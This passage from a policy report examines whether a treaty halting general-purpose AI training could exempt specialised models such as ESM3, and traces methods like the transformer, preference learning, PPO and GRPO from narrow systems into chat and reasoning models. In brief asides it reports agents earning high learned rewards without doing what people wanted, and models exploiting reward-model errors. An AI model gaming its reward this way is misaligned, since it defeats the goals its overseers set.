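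If a halt adopted this criterion, a developer could train a protein model of any size, provided it generated no language. Inspectors could check that condition more easily than they could judge a developer's intentions. The criterion would also account for one way a protein model could become more general. If EvolutionaryScale extended ESM3's function keywords into full sentences and trained the model to converse, it would generate language and could fall under the halt.

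### Two American approaches to data

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in 2025, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on a broad dataset, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. Its safety duties apply only to frontier models, which Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, describe as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest ESM3 model used about a ninetieth of that amount, so these duties do not apply to it, whether or not it counts as a foundation model.

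If the threshold were lower, regulators would have to decide whether ESM3's dataset is broad. It contains 2.78 billion natural proteins, and its sources include a collection of more than a billion antibody sequences from 80 studies. A biologist might well call it one of the broadest datasets in the field, though none of it concerns history, law or programming. Regulators could not decide this by counting tokens, because a very large dataset can still cover only one subject.

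During a halt, inspectors could apply a data-breadth test before training begins by examining the proposed data, without relying on what developers say the model is for. But someone has to decide how to measure breadth. Text is a single type of data, yet it covers almost every subject. A collection of physics textbooks would look narrow by topic, but a model trained on it would learn to read, explain and calculate. Regulators would have to consider both the subjects in the data and the general skills a model could learn from it.

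President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used a simpler test based on training data. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government, but for models trained primarily on biological sequence data the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Regulators only had to establish what kind of data the developers had mainly used, not whether a biological model was general. The largest ESM3 model exceeded the biological threshold about tenfold, and the order was still in force when EvolutionaryScale presented the model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

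The MIRI draft treaty is the only one of these texts that would have stopped the largest ESM3 model. It restricts models by training compute alone, and this model used 7% more than the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Rule | 1.4 billion parameters | 7.7 billion | 98.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Outside: too little compute, no language | Outside: too little compute, no language | Outside: no language |
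| California's SB 53 | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Order 14110 (rescinded) | Below the biological threshold | Below the biological threshold | Developer must report |
| MIRI draft treaty | No report needed | Approval needed before training | Prohibited unless exempted |

The middle-sized model, which designed esmGFP, would have needed approval under the MIRI draft but would have faced no requirements under the other three texts. The texts differ largely because they have different purposes. The executive order put biology under closer scrutiny because a model that can design proteins may be dangerous even if it can do nothing else. There is much less reason to include such a model in a halt meant to prevent superintelligence.

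### Whether breadth within one domain is generality

Qureshi and colleagues believe that ESM3's generality lies in the range of protein tasks it can do. It generates new sequences, predicts structures, proposes sequences for a given structure, labels functions and improves designs step by step, all with little or no retraining. Other software can build on its results. Its developers make a similar case in Biohub's *ESM3*, their announcement of the model, which states that generalist models trained on diverse data are outperforming specialist ones in many fields, including biology. ESM3's performance offers some support for this. On a standard set of structures, the largest version scored 0.895 out of 1 for accuracy, against 0.865 for ESMFold, an earlier model built specifically to predict structure.

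Some academic definitions would also include ESM3. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, consider a model general-purpose if its developers trained it by self-supervision and for no specific task beyond that. ESM3 fits this description well, since its pre-training consisted entirely of filling in hidden tokens. However, Wang and colleagues add that developers build some self-supervised systems for specific tasks, and that policy debates are about systems with broad abilities. Schwab and colleagues, by contrast, exclude models "specialized for one specific function or domain", and the words "or domain" are enough to exclude ESM3.

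The form of a model's training task cannot settle whether the model is narrow or general. ESM3 both predicts shapes and proposes sequences by filling in hidden tokens, which could be counted as a single task. But by that standard a language model would also be narrow, since it translates, writes code and answers medical questions by predicting the next token. It matters more how far learning one of a model's abilities helps with problems of another kind.

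The Commission's answer, in guidelines quoted by Qureshi and colleagues, is that models trained to generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities". A person can describe a legal dispute, a recipe or a plan for an experiment in words, but not in a chain of amino acids. ESM3 stores a great deal of knowledge, but almost all of it is about proteins, and users can access it only through the model's predictions about them.

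Qureshi and colleagues overstate their point, however, when they write that ESM3 receives no human-language input at any stage. Its function tokens come from written descriptions, users can prompt it with combinations of keywords, and a separate decoder can turn its predicted function tokens back into keywords. These keywords are labels without grammar, so they probably don't count as language in the Commission's sense. But there is a range of intermediate cases from labels to phrases to sentences, and a developer could move a model through them gradually.

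The Commission's criterion is also less consistent than its reasoning. It includes models that generate images from text, which the Commission justifies by the flexible content they can produce, although they can't hold a conversation or explain an argument. Language also may not be the only path to broad ability. An agent that learned to act in many unfamiliar environments might become quite general even if it could only output movements.

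A test of capabilities would go to the point more directly. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, summarise a framework that Burden and colleagues proposed in 2025, which judges whether a model is general-purpose by four components:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

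ESM3 would probably do poorly if evaluators posed problems in words or numbers, because it could not take them as input. If they posed problems about proteins, it might show some of the abilities they were testing for. The result would then depend on whether evaluators counted abilities limited to proteins or only those that apply across subjects. Since a halt is meant to hold back abilities that transfer, it makes sense to count only the latter. But evaluators can run such a test only on a model that is at least partly trained, which is the drawback that led MIRI to limit compute instead.

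### Proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four ways to bring ESM3 and similar models under European rules. The quickest would be for the Commission to interpret the Act's definition broadly and designate ESM3 as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose such risk, but the Commission can designate a model trained with any amount of compute if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This makes designation the remedy best suited to the downloadable version of ESM3. However, it would be hard to show that a model with 1.4 billion parameters matches the most advanced ones, particularly when the largest ESM3 performs so much better.

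The Commission could also revise its guidelines, either by dropping the language requirement or by adding a test for generality within a domain. Qureshi and colleagues would prefer to combine such a revision with designation. But under the corrected compute figures, dropping the language requirement would make only the largest ESM3 model meet the indicative criterion. To include the other two, the Commission would also have to lower the compute threshold or argue case by case that they are general despite falling below it.

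Qureshi and colleagues expect the gap they identify to apply also to AlphaFold and two protein-design models, RFdiffusion and ProtGPT2. Closing it with a domain-generality test would mean more documentation and safety work for these models' developers under the AI Act. If a halt used the same test, it could prohibit the models' successors.

Their third proposal avoids this problem. The EU would amend the Act so that the Commission could designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it was general-purpose. The Act's criteria for designation already mention biological sequences as a type of input and output, but the Commission can currently apply them only to general-purpose models. An amendment would be the most robust solution but also the slowest, because it would have to go through the full legislative process.

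The fourth is to rely on other laws. The EU could add the weights of biological models to its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which do not currently list them, or write AI provisions into its planned biotechnology legislation. Export controls would not address misuse within the EU, as Qureshi and colleagues point out. But such rules could govern access to a protein model for biosecurity reasons, and a halt on general-purpose training could then exempt the model.

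## The transformer and other methods that began in narrow systems

The transformer, the network design used in both ESM3 and today's large language models, began in a specialised system. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, built it to translate English into German and French, and described it in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). It is the clearest known case of method transfer, and most of the rules discussed so far would have allowed the work.

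### How attention works

The leading translation models before 2017 were mostly recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time and update a running summary after each. They cannot start on the tenth token until they have finished the ninth, so they make poor use of chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. Information about the first token can also affect the processing of the last only if it is preserved through every update in between.

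Researchers had already added a partial remedy called attention, which lets a model draw directly on the most relevant parts of the source sentence. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported a gain of 5 points from attention on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Those models were still recurrent, but Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrence and kept the attention.

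Take the sentence "The committee rejected the plan because it was expensive." To translate "it" into German, a model has to work out whether the word refers to the plan (*er*) or the committee (*es*). A transformer handles this as follows:

1. It turns each token into a list of numbers, 512 of them in the smaller of the two 2017 models, and adds further numbers that encode the token's position. Without these, attention would take no account of word order.
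2. It multiplies each list by three sets of learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The query and key are for matching tokens with one another, and the value carries the content to be passed on.
3. It compares the query for "it" with the key of every token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high total means a good match.
4. It divides each total by the square root of the list's length and converts the results into weights that add up to 1.
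5. It averages the values of all the tokens using those weights. The result is a new list of numbers for "it", which now contains a good deal of information about the plan.

The whole operation fits on one line:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, d is the length of each query, and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. Suppose queries have 64 entries and the totals for "plan", "committee" and "because" are 32, 16 and 0. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 4, 2 and 0. If these were the only tokens, softmax would give "plan" 87% of the weight, "committee" 12% and "because" under 2%. Without the division, "plan" would get all but about a ten-millionth of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when weights are this extreme, the training algorithm can make only very small adjustments.

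The smaller model runs eight of these operations in parallel in each layer, each with its own learned weights, so one can track grammar while another tracks what pronouns refer to. One stack of six layers processes the source sentence, and another generates the translation. The second stack has no access to later words, so it learns to predict each word from the ones before it. Language models pre-train on the same task, and many are essentially much larger versions of that second stack.

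A chip can process a whole training sentence at once because the calculation for one token doesn't depend on finishing the calculation for another. But attention compares every token with every other. For n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, an attention layer takes on the order of n² × d operations, against n × d² for a recurrent layer. With lists of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for 50 tokens, and about ten times as many for 5,000.

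### A training run far below the limits

The larger 2017 model trained for three and a half days on eight Nvidia P100 chips. Vaswani and colleagues estimated its training compute at 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP by multiplying the training time, the number of chips and an estimated 9.5 trillion operations per second per chip. They compared the model with the best earlier systems, including ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models.

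| Model | English–German BLEU | Training FLOP | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Smaller transformer | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Larger transformer | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The German result is more certain than the French one, which the paper reports as 41.8 in its abstract and results table but as 41.0 in its text. The lower score would beat every earlier single model but not the best ensemble.

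The MIRI draft treaty does not require anyone to report training runs below 10^22 FLOP, and the larger transformer used about 1/430 of that. The 16 H100 chips that the draft lets anyone keep outside monitored facilities could repeat the run in under 25 minutes at full speed. The team also trained many variants, but even 400 runs of this size would have used less than 10^22 FLOP in total. The other proposals for a halt set higher limits.

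The model would also have passed a purpose test, since translation is a specific application with obvious uses, and a capability test, because it could do little besides translate. A regulator applying Europe's guidelines might have hesitated because the model generates language, but it used less than 1/4,000 of the compute set as their threshold. Only the result of a data-breadth test is hard to predict. The model was trained on 4.5 million sentence pairs for German and 36 million for French, which a regulator could describe as one narrow kind of data or as text on a great many subjects.

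The draft treaty's condition that application research must not advance general cognitive capabilities could in principle have ruled out the transformer work. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a transformer to analyse the grammar of English sentences, and with almost no tuning it outperformed most specialised parsers. They wrote that they planned to try the design on images, audio and video. A reviewer who read this in 2017 might have suspected that the method would spread, but would have had little basis for predicting ChatGPT.

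For such cases, Scher and colleagues propose that each state set up secure infrastructure for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that turn out to be restricted research. This depends on somebody recognising the discovery before it is published. The translation team put its code online, and how easily anyone could have recognised the transformer as such a discovery beforehand depends on how large its advantage looked in 2017.

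### How much compute it saved

The draft treaty's figure of a 7.2-fold compute saving comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, 103 of them transformers, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's error from its size, its training data, its year and whether it is a transformer. They used it to calculate how much more compute another design would need to match a transformer. In their data, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, so the saving is equivalent to about two years of progress. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3.3 to 45.7, and Ho and colleagues consider experiments better suited to measuring single innovations.

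Estimates based on the original translation scores are higher. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimates a 20- to 50-fold saving in compute. The upper figure compares the larger transformer with the French ensemble, which used 52 times as much compute. But ensembles use a lot of extra compute to gain a point or so of BLEU. The best earlier single French model used only about five times as much compute as the larger transformer, and the best German one used about six times as much as the smaller transformer. The transformers scored higher in each of these comparisons, so the saving at equal quality would be larger than these ratios, but the scores don't show by how much.

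Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran the experiment. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks, at a range of small sizes and recorded how quickly each improved with compute. For both designs, the error above an unavoidable minimum falls as a power of compute, but it falls faster for transformers. If the error falls as C^(−a) for LSTMs and C^(−b) for transformers, with b larger than a, then the compute saved at a given error E grows in proportion to

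E^−(1/a − 1/b)

The exponent is negative, so the saving rises as the error target gets stricter. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5. Extending the two lines gives a saving of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, the saving reaches 352 times, even for a transformer without the refinements added since 2017.

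Ho and colleagues estimate a saving of only 6.6 times at 10^22 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the higher estimate. Part of the difference may come from their equation, which includes a steady yearly improvement that could include some of the transformer's contribution. The higher estimate, for 2023, is a very long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in either slope would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs, which might do better with similar effort.

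### Whether small models would reveal the next one

If the best methods show their value only at scale, a halt could keep researchers from finding them. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute would make such methods harder to discover and exploit, and that some might do worse than existing methods in a small trial. Sanderson and colleagues found signs of this when they trained small language models at two sizes. Techniques they had classed as dependent on scale hurt the smaller model and only matched the baseline in the larger one. Techniques they had classed as useful at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of up to 3.5.

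This is reassuring for anyone who wants to exempt specialised science, but less so given how little compute these experiments used. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, a model with 29 million parameters would need 57 trillion training tokens to reach 10^22 FLOP. The original transformer, a substantial improvement, needed 2.3 × 10^19. Even the shorter training run of the smallest ESM3 used about 29 times that, and it would still have fallen well below the treaty's reporting line. A specialised laboratory working lawfully under the draft could therefore test new designs at a scale where the transformer's advantage was already plain. It would miss only methods that need more than 10^22 FLOP to show an advantage.

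The treaty's timetable also depends on how algorithmic gains vary with scale. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, unmonitored runs will achieve the hundredfold saving they need to match the original upper limit in a little over four years. But Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of the improvement they can account for (measured on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefits grow with compute: the transformer, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data. For runs of about 10^16 FLOP, they think better algorithms may have reduced the compute needed only about 20-fold in a decade. At that pace, a hundredfold saving would take around 15 years.

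Four years is probably too short an estimate for a world where nobody can scale up, and 15 is probably too long, since 10^22 FLOP is a million times more than 10^16. The measured pace also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, would appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs but would have a constant twofold advantage over ordinary transformers. To know how fast its limits were eroding, a treaty body would have to measure progress against the methods already on its approved list.

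### From video games to chat models

Two other widely used methods began in 2017 as ways to train agents (programs that choose actions) on simulated robots and Atari video games.

The first deals with goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. It is hard to compute a score for a well-scrambled egg, but a person can easily say which of two attempts looks better. So the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked them to choose. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices by assigning a score to each moment of a clip:

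P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total scores of the two clips. If they are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 50%. If the first score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the human answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to earn high scores. People keep judging new clips as the agent improves, which stops the agent from exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

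The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added recordings of people playing. The combined method outperformed simple imitation in seven of nine games, but some agents earned high predicted rewards without doing what people wanted.

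The formula is not specific to video. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI replaced the clips with passages written by a language model, and asked people to pick the best of four instead of the better of two. In 2022 the company used the same approach, along with examples of good answers written by people, to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This is close to a comparison of models with and without the method, which is the evidence one would want for method transfer. But it does not separate the effect of the preferences from that of the written examples, and it measures how useful people found the answers rather than the model's knowledge.

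The second method is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, an algorithm for the reinforcement learning step. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested it on simulated robots that had to learn to move, and on Atari games. The problem it addresses is that attempts are expensive to collect, but an algorithm that learns too much from one batch can wreck a working agent. PPO reuses each batch several times and limits the change. For each action it maximises the smaller of

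r × A and clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A

where r is the action's new probability divided by its old one, A is how much better the result was than expected, and "clip" keeps r within the stated range. With ε at 0.2, an action that worked well and had a probability of 10% earns more credit as its probability rises to 12%, and none beyond that.

An earlier algorithm, TRPO, imposed a similar restraint with more complicated mathematics. *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017) used PPO to train simulated bodies to move, and describes PPO as an approximation of TRPO that is easier to run across many machines. OpenAI chose PPO for language models partly because of this convenience, and used it in both the 2019 experiments and InstructGPT. DeepSeek later simplified PPO into GRPO while working on a mathematics model.

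PPO was easier to replace than preference learning. Christiano and colleagues had trained their agents with TRPO and another existing algorithm, so preference learning did not depend on PPO. In 2023 researchers at Stanford showed that a language model could learn from preferences without a separate reinforcement learning step. A halt that suppressed PPO would probably have caused developers of chat models some delay and extra work. Suppressing the idea of learning a reward from comparisons would have caused more, although Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of earlier work on it, and their main contribution was making it work with large networks.

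A regulator applying a purpose test would also have had more evidence here than with the transformer. The researchers, at OpenAI and DeepMind, used robots and games as test beds and said openly that they wanted a way to communicate complex goals to capable systems in general. A regulator who considered that aim, and not only what the trained model did, could have classed the research correctly.

### Diffusion, a transfer with less to show

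Diffusion began as a way to generate images. During training, software adds random noise to a picture in steps until nothing recognisable is left, and a network learns to undo each step. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually to produce a new picture. Researchers published the idea in 2015, and by 2020 it was producing high-quality images.

Text is harder, because one cannot make a word slightly noisier. The usual solution is to hide words and train the model to restore them, almost exactly as ESM3 learns from proteins. In 2025 a Chinese team trained LLaDA, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, and reported that it was competitive with Meta's Llama 3, a conventional model of the same size. In May of that year Google demonstrated Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model. The main attraction was speed, since such a model can fill in many words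 at once instead of writing them one by one.

Diffusion has therefore given developers another way to build general-purpose language models, but those results don't show that it produces stronger ones. This makes diffusion weaker evidence for concern about carve-outs than the transformer or preference learning. Diffusion has also spread between specialised fields, and AlphaFold 3 uses it to place the atoms of a molecule.

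### Specialised systems that speed up training

A specialised system's output can also help general-purpose AI, even if nobody borrows the system's design. Three systems from Google and its DeepMind laboratory are the usual examples.

AlphaTensor, published in 2022, searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, which is most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. It treated the search as a game, using the approach that AlphaZero had used for chess and Go. Multiplying two four-by-four matrices takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 49 by a method from 1969. AlphaTensor found a method that takes 47, but it works only for arithmetic in which every number is 0 or 1, so it is no use for ordinary training. AlphaTensor also found routines for large matrices that ran 10% to 20% faster than the usual ones on two particular chips. That speedup was for single matrix multiplications,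 and a whole training run also spends time moving data and waiting for other chips.

AlphaChip arranges the components of a computer chip. Google has used it in designing several generations of the processors that train Gemini, its general-purpose model. How much it helped is disputed. Outside researchers who tried to reproduce the original results in 2023 found that it did not beat existing tools, and Google replied that they had left out an essential pre-training step. The draft treaty would restrict this use even if AlphaChip helped little, because it covers the design of better AI chips with any tool.

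AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the only one of the three with a reported saving in Gemini's training. It rewrites computer programs, tests each new version automatically and builds on the ones that score best. Google reported that it made one important routine 23% faster and that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the routine accounted for about a twentieth of the total. A 1% saving in compute equals less than four days of progress at the average pace that Ho and colleagues measured.

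Gemini models write the programs that AlphaEvolve proposes, so it is also not a specialised model and is better described as a general-purpose model applied to a narrow job. It needs no new training, so an exemption for specialised training would not affect it. If a halt left existing models in use, AlphaEvolve could keep running unless the halt's rules on research or model use covered its work.

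A routine that performs the same operations in less time lets a hidden cluster finish a prohibited run sooner, which leaves inspectors less time to find it. The routine does not let anyone train a larger model within a limit on FLOP, because the number of operations stays the same. A new way of multiplying matrices that needs fewer operations would shorten the hidden run and also allow a larger model within the limit.

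### Methods that stayed where they were

All these cases were found by tracing parts of today's general-purpose models back to their origins, which picks out only methods that transferred. A fairer test would start with every method published in specialised fields in a given year and count how many had been adopted in general-purpose models a decade later.

Some prominent methods are some evidence against transfer from narrow systems to general-purpose ones. AlphaFold 2, which solved much of the problem of predicting protein structures, contained modules built around geometry. One kept the estimated distances among any three amino acids consistent with a real triangle, and another gave the same answer however the molecule was rotated. Neither has an obvious use for text or became a standard part of language models. AlphaFold 3 replaced the second with a diffusion-based module.

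The failure of tree search is more informative, because people expected the method to transfer to language models. AlphaZero chose its moves by exploring a tree of possible continuations. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that it had tried a similar search without success while developing R1, its reasoning model. A chess position allows a few dozen moves, but the possible continuations of a sentence multiply far faster, and DeepSeek could not train a network to judge reliably which unfinished answers were promising. One laboratory's failure does not show that the method cannot transfer, and AlphaZero's search has since worked well for formal proofs, where a computer can check each step.

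Even successful methods usually contribute little. When Gundlach and colleagues tested common refinements to the transformer, most saved less than a factor of 1.5. Multiplying the separate savings also overstates the total. In small models, the product for all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs, was a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. Lists of transferred methods can therefore make specialised research look more important than it was. But the low success rate is only slightly reassuring, because a single success can be worth two years of progress or more, and nobody can tell in advance which method it will be.

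The transformer, preference learning and PPO came from Google, OpenAI and DeepMind, where researchers were already trying to build more general systems and chose translation, games and simulated robots as manageable problems. Diffusion came from university researchers in machine learning. None of the four methods came from biologists or meteorologists improving a tool for their own field. If that pattern held during a halt, regulators would learn more from who was doing specialised research, and what else they hoped to use it for, than from the subject of the training data.

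## GRPO: from a mathematics model to general reasoning models

In February 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in a paper about a mathematics model. Eleven months later it released R1, which it had trained with the same algorithm. R1 is a general reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem in writing before answering. GRPO is the clearest recent case of method transfer. The transfer took place inside one company, and at least 10 of the mathematics paper's 11 authors also worked on R1.

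### The mathematics model

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, call their model "domain-specific", but they built it from an existing DeepSeek code model with seven billion parameters. They continued that model's pre-training on 500 billion tokens. Mathematical web pages made up 56% of this text, program code 20% and ordinary prose 10%. They then fine-tuned the model on 776,000 worked problems and finished with GRPO on about 144,000 questions.

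The code model had scored 12.5% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The score rose to 36.2% after the continued pre-training, 46.8% after fine-tuning and 51.7% after GRPO, close to GPT-4's 52.9%. GRPO accounted for about five of the 39 points gained. It also raised the score on a Chinese school mathematics test from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the GRPO stage used only English questions.

The continued pre-training also changed the model's performance outside mathematics. Its score rose from 49.1% to 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and from 55.2% to 59.5% on a set of hard reasoning puzzles. Its score on one programming test fell from 60.4% to 52.6%. Some of the MMLU gain may come from the ordinary prose in the training mix, or from the mathematics questions in MMLU itself. But Shao and colleagues saw a similar effect in a much smaller model, whose MMLU score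 rose from 25.9% to 33.1% when they trained it on 150 billion tokens of mathematics after general training.

### How GRPO works

PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies, adjusts a model according to how much better each attempt turned out than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second network, called the value network, which predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer. This network is typically about as large as the model itself, so it uses a lot of memory and compute. Its predictions are also unreliable for long answers, because the reward comes only at the end and the model may reverse its reasoning before then.

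GRPO has no value network. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. If the rewards are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose the model writes four answers, and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, which gives advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. If only the first answer had been correct, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four are correct, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing.

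The training algorithm then maximises

J = average over the group of [ min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ]

Here ρᵢ is the new probability of answer i divided by its old probability, and the clipping is the same as in PPO. Dᵢ measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and β sets the size of the penalty for this. Without the penalty, J starts at 0 in the four-answer example, since every ρ is 1. If the correct answers become 10% more likely and the wrong ones 10% less likely, J is (1.1 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 1.1) / 4, or 0.1. With ε at 0.2, J cannot rise above 0.2, however far the probabilities move.

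Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers per question and scored them with a reward model. They applied the formula to each token and averaged the results over the length of each answer, a detail that later researchers changed.

### From mathematics to R1

DeepSeek described R1 in a 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, and in a peer-reviewed paper published in *Nature* that September, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a general language model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. They gave R1-Zero no human examples of reasoning to copy.

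The rewards came from simple rules. A program compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran the model's code against a set of tests. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0, as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* explains. A further reward encouraged the model to separate its reasoning from its answer. Training ran for 10,400 steps, and at each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

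R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of several answers. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried alternatives. But it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and it performed poorly at writing and open-ended questions.

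To make R1, the company alternated between fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. It first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable, conversational solutions, then applied GRPO with rule-based rewards, adding one for keeping to a single language. It next fine-tuned the model on reasoning examples as well as writing and other general material, about 800,000 examples in all according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Finally, it applied GRPO again, with rule-based rewards for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and safety.

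Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | Before first GRPO stage | After first GRPO stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 68.9 | 74.1 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.3 | 17.8 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
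| Arena-Hard (quality of responses) | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 92.3 |

The two middle columns show the same model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It gained 15 points in mathematics. It also improved well beyond competition problems, by nearly ten points on MMLU-Pro and ten on short factual questions, but lost four on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the responses. The training questions covered programming and logic as well as mathematics, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on mathematics alone.

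Most of the later improvement on Arena-Hard came from the last stage, when the researchers added general requests and preference-based rewards for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. They didn't continue longer because extended training against a reward model can teach a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. R1 was only slightly better than DeepSeek-V3 at software engineering, where checking each attempt takes too long for large-scale reinforcement learning.

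### What later researchers changed

Two variants from 2025, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, correct side effects of the original formula. Because that formula averages over the length of each answer, each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens receives only a quarter of the penalty it would in a wrong answer of 500, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Dr. GRPO drops this averaging.

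It also drops the division by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never answers correctly. With the division, a question that the model gets right once in 16 attempts has about half the total influence of one that it gets right eight times, compared with about a quarter without the division. DAPO discards questions on which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, since they provide no training signal, and samples others instead. It also raises the upper clipping limit so that unlikely but useful tokens can become more common.

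Researchers were still adjusting the formula in October 2026. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) trains models to state how confident they are, using a continuous reward. Under the original formula, rewards of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81 would produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, even though the rewards in the first set barely differ. The paper therefore subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

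GRPO is also widely used outside DeepSeek. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a foundational algorithm for reasoning in language models and notes that it is used to train agents to operate external tools. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies it to mobile networks, calls it the "de facto" choice for training models to reason. GRPO was thus first used in a mathematics model, then in general-purpose models, and later in specialised models again.

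### How much of the credit belongs to GRPO

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) contains the closest thing to a comparison with and without GRPO. DeepSeek trained a 16-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with GRPO and with PPO. PPO did considerably worse at its usual settings, but came close to matching GRPO after the researchers changed one setting, which controls how far PPO relies on the value network's predictions of later rewards. This is a single comparison on a fairly small model, by the company that invented GRPO. It suggests that GRPO mainly made training cheaper and easier to set up.

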